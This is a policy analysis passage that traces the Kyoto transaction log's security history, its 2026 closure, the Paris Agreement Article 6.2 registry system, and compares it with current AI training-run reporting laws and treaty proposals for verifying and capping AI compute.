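### What governments adopted

Governments asked for more detail in June 2014. The working group sent a longer questionnaire to 37 national registries that October, and 26 had replied by December. The European Commission answered the questions about the shared system on behalf of all the countries in it. In March 2015 the administrator sent each registry that had replied an individual risk assessment and recommendations.

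The following month, as IISD (2015) reported, the secretariat published the group's recommendations for further controls and an estimate of the resources they would need. Governments settled the matter in June. Their decisions, set out in the UNFCCC's *Matters relating to the administrator of the international transaction log* (2015), came to three tasks:

- The administrator would develop requirements for registries to keep inventories of their information assets, which include data and equipment.
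- The administrators of the log and the registries would update their common procedure for handling security incidents.
- In 2016 the log's administrator would look again at registries that had reported gaps in their plans for keeping services running after a disaster.

The log's existing budget, about €5.5 million for 2014 and 2015, could cover all three. The list left out both suggestions from 2012, compulsory outside audits and an instruction to disconnect registries under attack. It was closer to business as usual than to the full programme the group had recommended.

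Work on the incident procedure went quickly, and registry managers had a draft by September. According to the UNFCCC, another working group, on fighting crime in the registries, had produced nothing substantive by November 2014. Over the following year it agreed on its priorities and met several times to exchange information.

In July 2015 the log's service desk introduced optional digital certificates that let registry managers verify that an email came from the desk. This was five and a half years after the fake registry emails. The certificates did not cover emails to companies, which the thieves had targeted.

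### Why the administrator could not insist

The log's administrator worked for the governments whose registries it wanted to improve. It could refuse to connect a registry that failed the technical tests, but by September 2015 all 37 national registries had connected. New compulsory controls would have required the governments' agreement.

For connected registries, the administrator relied mainly on annual assessments, which went to the expert teams reviewing each country. Each assessment depended on the country submitting its national inventory report. The UNFCCC received 38 of these reports in 2012 but only five in the year to September 2015, so it completed only five assessments that year. A government that ignored security advice was therefore unlikely to face even a critical report that year.

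The European Commission had more power over its member states than the transaction log's administrator had over the countries that ran registries. The Commission could adopt binding registry rules, and in January 2011 it kept registries closed until they proved that they met its requirements. Under the UNFCCC budget proposal for 2016 and 2017, the log's administrator was still to improve security "in collaboration with" the registry managers.

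Governments had some reason not to spend more. By 2015 fewer than ten of the connected registries were outside the European system. On the registry managers' recommendation, the log would also stop transfers between countries of units from the first Kyoto period after 18 November 2015. Expensive new controls would have taken time to install and protected a shrinking market. This argument was much weaker in 2012, when the registry managers first asked for compulsory audits.

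### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors' *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015), which summarised an audit using evidence from seven countries, still called the Union registry "high-risk" three years after it opened. The auditors wanted tighter controls on account opening and better monitoring of transactions, though they acknowledged a marked fall in reported incidents. Carbon Pulse also reported that the new security measures had helped protect the market from abuse.

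National offices still opened the accounts, so a criminal could look for the least careful one and, once approved, hold an account in the same registry as everyone else. The auditors also found too little cooperation between national regulators and the Commission, and no EU-level supervision of the carbon market. The Commission accepted their recommendations.

The reforms also had not settled the legal status of allowances. According to *Security interests over emission allowances*, the auditors asked the Commission to analyse the benefits of treating allowances as property throughout the EU, and to consider a way of registering claims by lenders who accept them as security for a loan. A lender has to know what it can seize if the borrower fails to pay, and without common rules this could vary by country.

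Much of the audit concerned how governments ran the scheme from 2008 to 2012, before or just as the Union registry opened. It is a useful record of the first few years, but it does not show how well the registry would withstand an attack today.

### What one registry put at risk

A break-in at the Union registry could expose accounts from every participating country, whereas before 2012 a break-in at the Czech registry could expose only Czech accounts. Faults could spread in the same way. An early example was probably the two nights in 2012 when 29 registries failed to match the log's records.

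Centralisation also removed an outside check, because transfers of EU allowances no longer had to go through the UN log. The Commission now ran both the registry and the log that checked it. When one institution runs both, one system can still detect errors in the other, but they are more likely than separately run systems to share a mistaken rule or a careless contractor.

### Centralisation or better security

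It is unclear how much centralisation contributed to the fall in incidents, because other things changed at about the same time. National registries had to improve their security in early 2011 before they could reopen. Many of the new account safeguards arrived with the shared system in June 2012. The price of an allowance also fell by more than half between April 2011 and the end of 2012, which made theft less profitable.

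The most useful period to study would be the roughly 16 months between the first reopenings in February 2011 and the move to the shared system, because the registries were then better protected but still separate. If thefts had already become rare by then, better security alone would explain most of the decline. The auditors' summary lacks the yearly incident counts needed to settle this, and the UNFCCC's reports for 2014 and 2015 contain no comparable figures for registries outside Europe.

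Germany's registry, which used phone codes, escaped the January attacks, and this is some evidence that a national registry could be safe. But it was not the only registry to escape them, so the codes may not have been the reason.

Centralisation is easier to justify if the problem was getting every country to act. Many EU members had been slow to introduce even the minimum security standards, and a shared registry let the Commission improve security for all of them at once. The UN's administrator had to ask each country separately, and 11 of the 37 national registries had not answered its security questionnaire by the end of 2014.

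## The log's closure in 2026 and its successor under the Paris Agreement

By 2015 governments had little reason to spend more on the log, and by 2025 it had very little left to check. The second round of Kyoto targets covered 2013 to 2020, and transfers between national registries ended with that round's final settlement in September 2023.

The log was working better than ever. The UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2025) shows that in the year to September 2025, the average transaction took 1.1 seconds, none failed, and the nightly comparisons found no mismatched records. But only four transactions moved units between registries, all from the CDM registry. Another 5,031 cancelled project credits. The UNFCCC spent about €2.2 million on the log in the 20 months to August 2025, or roughly €260 per transaction, more than ten times the 2009 figure.

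Another UNFCCC document of November 2025 contains a draft of the decision, in which governments gave their reasons for closing the log: every country with a second-round target had met it, the number of transactions was falling, and national registries cost a lot to maintain. Liechtenstein had only recently met its target, retiring the last of its required units on 9 September 2025 after a case before the Compliance Committee. An earlier UNFCCC draft had left open whether the log would close at the end of 2025 or the end of 2026, and governments settled on 31 March 2026.

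The closure very probably went ahead on that date, but the UNFCCC does not seem to have announced it. Its web notice, updated in December 2025, still lists the closure as "scheduled". The UNFCCC's *Budget for the international transaction log* (2025), also a draft, set aside €615,000 for January to September 2026 to wind down the log, retire its equipment and archive its records. The administrator's role was to end on 30 September.

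### What a registry could do without the log

The December notice from the UNFCCC warned governments that, once disconnected, a registry would probably wait for an approval it could no longer receive unless someone changed its code or settings.

| Action | After disconnection |
|---|---|
| Cancelling units | Impossible unless the government modified the registry |
| Moving units between accounts of the same type in one registry | Possible only if the software already allowed it without the log |
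| Receiving credits from the CDM registry | Impossible |
| Creating or cancelling credits inside the CDM registry | Possible until 31 December 2026, because the UNFCCC was adapting that registry to work alone |

The loss of cancellations mattered most because they made up almost all of the remaining transactions. A company that had bought project credits to offset its emissions voluntarily and still held them in a national registry had to cancel them before the registry disconnected. The UNFCCC published this warning less than four months before the closing date. No country missed its target because of the closure, since all the retirements were complete, but a system that blocks every transaction it cannot check needs a plan for its own closure.

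### Trading under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, rather than having an assigned amount. The targets differ in form. Article 6.2 lets countries trade emission reductions and removals, known as internationally transferred mitigation outcomes (ITMOs).

Two countries that trade reductions under the Paris Agreement adjust their emissions accounts instead of moving part of a fixed limit. Ghana and Switzerland, for example, have an agreement on lower-emission rice farming. If Ghana sells Switzerland 1,000 tonnes of reductions, Ghana adds 1,000 tonnes to the emissions it counts against its own target and Switzerland subtracts 1,000. These entries are called "corresponding adjustments". If Switzerland subtracts the tonnes but Ghana doesn't add them, both countries have counted the same reduction.

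Every government that takes part must use a registry to track its ITMOs. According to Pacific Alliance's *Establishment of registries or other digital infrastructure* (2026), it can build its own, use the UN's or use an existing platform. The rest of the system is central:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| International registry (optional) | Tracks ITMOs for countries that choose to use it |
| Centralised accounting and reporting platform | Receives and publishes countries' reports and authorisations |
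| Article 6 database | Stores the reported figures and looks for inconsistencies |
| Expert review teams | Examine each country's initial report and its two-yearly reports |

The UNFCCC secretariat runs the first three and organises the reviews. When it asked governments which registry they wanted, 61 replied. The UNFCCC's *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches* (2025) reports that 38 preferred a section of the international registry and 27 were interested in connecting their own, with some choosing both.

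### Checks before a transfer and after a report

Most checks before a transfer are national. The selling country must authorise the reductions and their use. Since 2024 the authorisation has had to include its date and duration, among other details, according to Climate & Company's *COP29 Comprehensive Article 6 Debrief* (2024). The registry then applies its own rules. In the international registry, for instance, companies need a government's permission to hold an account, and ITMOs can move only between accounts linked to the same agreement between countries.

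No central body has to approve the transfer. The UNFCCC's *Options for funding the activities related to the infrastructure and processes* (2026) lists the functions of the Article 6 database in detail, and clearing transactions is not one of them.

The central checks begin when a country reports:

1. The country submits its figures for the year, including authorisations, transfers and uses of ITMOs. Pacific Alliance's *Compliance with Article 6.2 reporting requirements* (2026) gives the deadline as 15 April of the following year.
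2. The database checks that the submission is in the right format and then looks for inconsistencies in the figures. A government can run a draft through this check before submitting it, but that is voluntary, and the transfers have already happened.
3. The secretariat notifies the country of any problem and publishes the result. The UNFCCC's *Key Outcomes from COP29 Article 6 of the Paris Agreement* gives three possible labels: "no inconsistencies identified", "inconsistencies identified" and "not available".
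4. Significant or persistent inconsistencies go to the expert reviewers. The platform also publishes the names of countries that leave problems unresolved or do not respond.

Governments have agreed to request that nobody use ITMOs with inconsistencies. A request is weaker than the Kyoto log's refusal.

Expert reviewers also use the word "inconsistency" for a report that fails to explain something the rules require. The first reviews, in October 2024, covered six countries. All five reviews that the UNFCCC had completed by October 2025 found such gaps, for example in explanations of how countries authorised ITMOs or made sure that a deal did not raise global emissions. Countries could fix the gaps in their next report and could trade in the meantime. Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) said in June that UN teams had declared inconsistencies in every review to date, but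 this does not mean that every country had counted reductions twice.

Some governments or observers evidently thought the reviewers were exceeding their role. In Carbon Pulse's *Article 6.2 TERs are in their lane* (2026), a senior UNFCCC official denied that the reviewers were applying the rules of the separate UN crediting scheme under Article 6.4.

### The compromise at Baku

Governments argued for years about what the international registry should do. Some wanted it to issue and transfer units, which would have helped countries without their own systems. The United States wanted a much smaller registry, which Sustainable Investor's *Carbon markets Baku boost* describes as collecting each country's annual balances and leaving individual transactions to national registries. The EU wanted controls on the quality of the credits that the registry recorded.

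IETA's *Article 6 Position Briefs ahead of COP29* (2024) sets out the objections to a registry that handled transactions: it would need stronger security, perhaps paid for by new fees or taxes, and UN involvement could expose the trading countries to delays and political interference. The worry about security was reasonable after the thefts of 2010 and 2011, but leaving transactions to national systems does not remove the risk, because a small country building a registry from nothing may struggle to protect it, as several European countries did.

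Both camps worried about the registry issuing units without anyone setting standards for them.

At the Baku climate conference in November 2024, Singapore's minister Grace Fu reported a possible solution, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) calls a "dual layer registry system". The international registry would be an accounting layer to track units. The secretariat would separately offer more functions, including transfers, to countries that asked for them.

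The decision that followed, which the UNFCCC's *Article 6.2 International Registry and Additional Registry Services (ARS)* (2026) quotes, gave each side something:

- Countries without a registry could ask the secretariat for a service in which to issue units.
- Other registries could connect to the international one to view and transfer authorised credits from the Article 6.4 scheme.
- Providing these services would not give the UN any supervision over national registries.
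- Recording a unit would not mean that the UN or other governments endorsed its quality.

The EU got the least of what it had asked for. Smith School's *Article 6 in focus* concluded that even a unit in the UN's own registry might not have environmental integrity. The Kyoto log had the same limitation in the case of the Ukrainian coal heaps, but under the Paris Agreement governments wrote it into the rules.

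In the system that the secretariat has since built, the optional service holds reductions that a country has authorised or plans to authorise. When the country first transfers them, they become ITMOs and move to the international registry. That registry collects annual balances and, according to the UNFCCC's *International registry and additional registry services (ARS)*, can also carry out later transfers between account holders.

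Mondaq's *Article 6 of the Paris Agreement decoded* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has announced its intention to leave the UNFCCC, so the United States may no longer be a party able to object.

### How much was working by late 2026

Lack of money was the main obstacle. Governments approved budgets of €15.7 million for the Article 6.2 work from 2022 to 2025, but only €2.6 million, about a sixth, was available, including €1 million left over from Kyoto's joint implementation scheme. In November 2025 the secretariat said it could not afford to start buying the full central platform, so countries were still using an interim version from 2024. The secretariat had a tool that checked the format of submissions but was only beginning to work on comparing the figures. In May 2026 it reported that the shortage of money had left the system incomplete.

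Work on the registry sped up once it had a contractor. Development started in January 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Development of Paris Agreement Article 6 registry infrastructure begins* (2026), and a test version was ready in April. The test version could not connect to other registries or to the central platform, and staff had to record first transfers by hand.

The secretariat launched the first real version on 16 November 2026, during the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, and called it a "soft launch". Governments could apply to open a section, but the secretariat would open it only provisionally until it had procedures for verifying identities. The instructions for requesting individual accounts were still marked "coming soon". The hub that will let different registries exchange data was to follow.

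Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the conference adopted decisions on carbon markets under Article 6. It is unclear whether they changed the Article 6.2 registries or funded the missing parts. UA.News' *COP31 draft calls for review of UN carbon market rules* describes, from a draft text, a dispute over whether the Article 6.4 scheme's cautious rules gave projects too few credits.

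National systems were at different stages too. Uganda unveiled its carbon register, which is meant to record projects, approvals and credits, at the same conference. allAfrica's *Uganda Launches National Carbon Register to Tighten Market Oversight* (2026) says the ministry still plans to add an accounting system that can interact with international registries.

### One transfer, two different records

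Suppose one country sells emission reductions to another in 2027. The buyer's registry records 1,000 tonnes and the seller's records 900. If nobody notices, both countries will count the same 100 tonnes.

| | Kyoto log | Article 6.2 with two separate registries |
|---|---|---|
| When does the mismatch come to light? | Usually before completion, otherwise in the nightly comparison | After both countries report, by 15 April 2028 if they are on time |
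| Who finds it? | The log | The Article 6 database, once its comparison of figures works |
| What happens to the units? | The log blocks further transactions in them until someone corrects the records | The label shows an inconsistency, and governments are asked not to use them |
| What if a country does nothing? | The units stay blocked | The problem goes to expert review and the platform publishes it |

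The Kyoto log could usually prevent this error because both registries worked from one proposal that the log had cleared. Under Article 6.2, the two countries in this example would have 13 months to find the mistake themselves before the central check could detect it. The wait would be three and a half months for a sale on 31 December and more than 15 months for one on 1 January.

The log also kept its own record of every transaction, so it could show which registry's records differed from it. The Article 6 database contains only what countries report. If one country reports 900 units and the other 1,000, the database can show the mismatch, but someone will have to check the contract or the registries to find out which figure is right.

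This difference mostly disappears if both countries use the international registry. They would then share one record of the transfer, and the registry would automatically fill in the figures for their annual reports. The long wait therefore results from letting countries keep separate registries without a live check between them.

The log blocked bad transactions, but Kyoto still needed checks after countries reported. In 2023, 36 countries submitted yearly tables of their units, and eight countries' tables did not match the log, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the administrator of the international transaction log* (2023). The errors concerned units carried over from the first round and temporary credits that had expired. The administrator worked with the eight countries to correct them.

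### The case for each design

Pre-clearance is better when a mistake is hard to undo. An airline may buy ITMOs to meet its obligations under the UN's aviation offsetting scheme and use them months before the countries' reports reach the database. Scoop's *Complex Article 6 Rules Pave Way To Unruly Carbon Markets* makes a related complaint that some information about credits for airlines may arrive very late. Countries can correct their accounts afterwards, but somebody still has to decide whether the airline, the seller or a government makes up the missing tonnes.

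A late check does less harm when it concerns a government's own target. Countries settle their accounts over several years, so they can correct an error found in 2028 before they use the figures to judge whether they met a target for 2030. The Paris targets also give a central system less to check in advance, because they come without assigned amounts. This is a good reason not to copy all of the log's checks, but a central system could still compare the two sides of a transfer as it happens, using only the registries' messages. Governments left that check out mainly because some of them did not want a UN system standing between two countries that had agreed on a deal.

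Checking later also lets trading start before the central system is ready. The Nature Conservancy's *Key Takeaways on Article 6 at COP29* reports one completed Article 6.2 trade by the Baku conference, two years before the international registry opened. Under Kyoto rules that trade would have had to wait, as European buyers of project credits did until October 2008. Countries with their own registries can also keep trading if the Article 6 database breaks down or closes.

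The successor doesn't seem to save much money. The UNFCCC estimates that the registry, platform and database, along with technical standards and a forum for registry managers, will cost about €0.9 million a year to run. The log cost about €1.3 million a year at the end. Neither figure includes the expert reviews, and the estimate is for an unfinished system.

The larger difference may be who has a reason to pay, which would matter for any reporting system, including one for AI training runs. Governments often paid their fees for the log late, but one that refused to pay could lose access to the market. By November 2025, no government owed fees for that year or any earlier one. The Article 6 database has depended mostly on voluntary contributions, and a government that gives nothing can still sell its reductions. A government whose figures are wrong may even be better off without a working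 database.

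## AI training-run reporting in current laws and treaty proposals

Most current AI laws work more like the Paris Agreement's registries than like the Kyoto log. A developer reports to a government and can continue its work without clearance from an international body. The laws also differ in what they count, so a developer may have to report a model under EU law but not under California law.

### What the laws require

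Four sets of rules matter most for large models, although New York's main duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

| | EU: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | China: generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, defined much as in California | Companies offering generative AI to the public |
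| To whom | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services and the public | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| When | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will reach it | At release, within 15 days of an incident, and about every three months on internal use | Registration from November 2026, and within 72 hours of an incident from January 2027 | Mostly before launch |
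| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | None based on computation |
| Run or model | The model, possibly while the run is still going | The released model, and risks from models used internally | The company and its released models | The public service |

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to report training runs. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission if the total computation used to train a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, because the law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so they usually know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

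The Commission does not approve the run. The developer must show that the model meets the threshold, but can still argue that the model is harmless. It must also keep technical records, including the number of FLOP, the training time and the energy used, and give them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These records are probably the best data on training runs that any national or regional authority can currently demand.

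But the Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market. The Commission might never learn about a model trained in Texas and used only inside the company that made it. The Act also leaves out systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that developers will comply. The Act also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any. Smaller open-source teams had, and four of the five summaries reviewed passed. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. Outsiders can see when a public summary is missing, but they would find it much harder to spot a missing notice to the Commission.

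California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers once they begin training a model intended to use more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, but they do not have to tell the state that the run has begun. They publish a report on the model when they release it. The largest developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A summary could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but it need not include the number of operations used in training or where the training took place.

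New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53 and added a registration requirement. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Registration identifies the company and its owners, much like the list of account holders in a Kyoto registry, but it has no equivalent of the units those registries track. A company files the same registration however many training runs it plans.

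In China, a company's duties depend on whether it offers a service to the public. In The Indian Express' interview *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that companies may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch, and that regulators can inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms. Regulators can therefore examine how a company trained its model afterwards, but they have no general right to be told about a run in advance. A Chinese framework document asks developers to check safety during training, but Zhao described it as guidance.

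Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new model trained with that much compute would be at twice the EU threshold but only a fifth of the American ones, and in China the amount would not matter.

### The American rule that never took effect

The United States briefly had a rule closer to true reporting of training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the threshold for models trained mainly on biological data as 10²³ FLOP.

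In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they had carried out or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on topics such as safety tests and protection of the finished model against theft, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

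Companies would also have reported any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. The two thresholds fit together:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so the job might take a month. The government would have had a list of reportable runs and a list of the clusters able to carry one out within weeks. If a company had reported a new cluster but no runs for a year, officials would have had a reason to ask what it was doing. The EU, California and New York laws provide no comparable list of clusters to compare with their reports on models.

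The bureau's proposed rule depended on the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule, and the rule never took effect.

No federal replacement had become law by late 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, with transparency rules similar to those in California and New York. The draft would require developers to hire licensed outside auditors. It would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, so a stricter state rule on reporting training runs would probably have to wait. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition, and the Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical. Around the same time, Trump signed an executive order that set up evaluations and early government access to new models, but only for companies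 that volunteer.

### Reporting between governments

Governments appear to have no arrangement for reporting training runs to each other or to an international body. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected voluntary statements from AI companies about how they manage risk, but these statements do not list training runs.

The most important recent step is an agreement between China and the United States to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced the channel, along with regular talks on AI risks and benefits, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Trump made clear that there would be limits, saying that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", as quoted in AP's *China, US agree to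 establish AI safety channel* (2026).

Even a channel for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents would need a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its main AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

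Even if the channel works, each country will learn very little from it about the other's training, because a country whose runs all go smoothly would have nothing to report.

China's top diplomat promised to speed up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. It is unclear whether the organisation would collect any reports.

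### A central agency or national regulators

Existing laws give each government only part of the information about AI training runs. Several researchers have proposed treaties to combine this information, and they disagree most about how much of it a central body should receive.

The most centralised design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to postpone the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the text of a draft treaty, which sorts training runs by size:

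- Below 10²² FLOP, nobody has to report anything.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the state reports the run to a central agency before it begins.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is illegal. So is any additional training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed the agency's approval. GPT-4 would have been about 20 times over the limit.

A report would include all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP. The state would also have to let the agency's staff examine the training data under supervision. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run would count as approved. But the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked, and the state could only appeal. During the run, the agency could ask for saved copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

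This is pre-clearance, as in the Kyoto system, but people would decide after reading code. The Kyoto log usually finished within a minute because it compared a few numbers. The agency would also hold much more sensitive material than the log did. Under the draft, it would keep the reports confidential unless it concluded that a run had broken the treaty. It would then send the other members enough information to judge for themselves.

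National governments would still do much of the work. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI design, describes domestic bans, chip monitoring and tracking of chip production, with international checks so that rivals can trust each other. The MIRI researchers do not expect governments to adopt the full agreement soon and suggest building up to it in stages.

Belfield would have companies report planned large training runs mainly to their national regulators. Later, regulators might require a risk assessment, perhaps in the form of a "safety case", the structured argument that operators make before building or running a nuclear power plant. Eventually, regulators might require advance approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national systems, monitor them and, in time, try out inspections of data centres.

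States would have a strong reason to join, because a separate agreement on chips would bar any state without a certified national system from importing the most advanced ones. Under Kyoto's similar eligibility rule, a country that could not count its emissions lost access to the emissions trading market. The chip rule would probably hurt more, because a country without advanced chips could not train large models. It would matter less to a country that learned to make its own advanced chips.

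Belfield's case relies on the small number of companies involved. He thought regulators could focus on the five to ten biggest AI companies. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledged that his proposals would be much less convincing if developers could train equally capable models without such concentrated hardware.

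Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2025. Developers of models above a computing threshold would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Development could otherwise continue, whereas MIRI's draft would ban large runs from the start.

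The proposals also differ widely on compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four set a threshold. MIRI's ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues' at 10²⁵, and Miotti's and Aguirre's at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Miotti's and Aguirre's plans would require licences or monitoring from 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run the size of GPT-4's would be legal with oversight under those two plans and illegal under the other two. A treaty secretariat could handle a few reports a year by hand, but MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP would bring in many more, probably including some from universities.

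### Checking what a developer declares

A central agency with a full set of reports still has to check whether they are true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available methods, and its researchers also interviewed 18 experts. The paper focuses on operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and the methods it covers could support many different rules.

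In this framework, a developer declares its large models, a data centre declares its large customers and how much computing each one used, and a state declares the large clusters on its territory. Inspectors must then confirm that the declared computing did what the developer claims and make sure that nobody left anything out, whether spare computing time in a known data centre or a whole data centre that the state hid.

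The second job includes "compute accounting", in which the declared uses have to add up to what the chips could have done. The basic calculation is simple:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak speed achieved × time in seconds

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run uses 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. At 30 per cent, it uses 0.78 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has nothing to notify. The data centre might charge the same in both cases because it bills for time. An inspector would need to estimate how fast the chips ran, perhaps from the electricity they used, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved research problem.

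They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

1. Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips have done.
2. Devices on the cables between chips copy the data passing through, and inspectors compare it with the declared use.
3. Sensors measure things like power consumption, and a secure computer repeats parts of the declared training to see whether it gets the same result.
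4. Employees can report violations confidentially.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

The last three could begin fairly soon, because they need little new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The other three could give more precise answers, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could evade them until researchers solve a long list of technical problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that the treaty proposals in general rely on tools, such as computing meters inside chips, that are not yet good enough for the task.

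Training runs may also be getting easier to hide. A developer can now spread a run over many smaller sites connected by the internet, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that rules written for large, visible data centres could miss it. MIRI proposes monitoring clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. That would close much of the gap, but it would require inspecting a very large number of ordinary computer rooms.

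Chip registries would help with both problems, since a state can't easily hide a cluster if other governments know where the chips went. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, recording each change of owner and checking some chips at random. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chip registries, along with licences that chips can check without an internet connection. A numbered chip with a recorded owner is the closest thing in these proposals to a Kyoto unit with a serial number. Unlike a Kyoto unit, the chip is a physical object, so someone can visit the data centre and check that it is there.

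### Permits for computing capacity

Some proposals go further and limit computing itself, with permits that companies can trade. The most ambitious is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted disaster. *AI 2040* is a long fictional history in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superhuman AI until 2040. Thomas Larsen and five co-authors recommend the deal but do not expect governments to follow it.

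The plan's limit on machine production is the part most like Kyoto. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main passage, in which the participating countries agree that their production of robots and AI chips may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and computing capacity equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Demand is so high that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. At that price, permits for all 80 million would be worth $16 trillion, giving companies and governments plenty of reason to miscount.

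In their introduction to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year and say that permit revenue would fund a dividend to citizens. They probably mean a limit on growth in the economy as a whole, because a fourfold increase is two doublings.

A country's cap would play much the same role as a Kyoto assigned amount. According to the review, caps would be hard to agree on because one based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to one based on the number of robots each country already has. Kyoto's negotiators mostly started from each country's 1990 emissions, which later left Russia and Ukraine with enormous surpluses.

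A company used up a Kyoto unit when it emitted a tonne, but a permitted chip can train models for years. A register of permits would therefore show how much computing capacity a country has, but not what anyone does with it.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, AI companies would make nearly all their research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that anyone could see the same training code and designs as a company's own researchers, and could run the same experiments. If one country disliked what another's companies were doing, the two would discuss it and might agree on a ban. A reporting form becomes much less important if everyone can read the code, but few governments or companies would accept that much openness. Publishing research also wouldn't expose a secret project, so the plan needs monitored data centres as well.

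According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's permit system does not initially cover the chips in ordinary consumer devices, because nobody could secretly gather enough of them. If production of these chips looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might have to issue permits for them too, or redesign them so that they can't train AI.

Another proposal for trading permits is closer than Plan A to the carbon market in what it counts. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, takes the EU Emissions Trading System as his model. A regulator would cap the total computation available for risky training runs over a period, and developers would need permits for the amount they use. Independent evaluators would adjust the requirement based on safety. For example, a careful developer given a multiplier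 of 0.5 would need permits for only 10²⁶ FLOP to do a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The multiplier is clever but awkward to apply. Nobody can test a model before the run that creates it, so evaluators would have to judge the company's safeguards or its previous models. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties rather than by checking every run as it happens. He admits that developers might split a run into pieces to stay under the threshold, and that carbon markets suffered from too many permits and questionable credits.

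Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a market too, but mainly to reward efficiency and reduce energy use.

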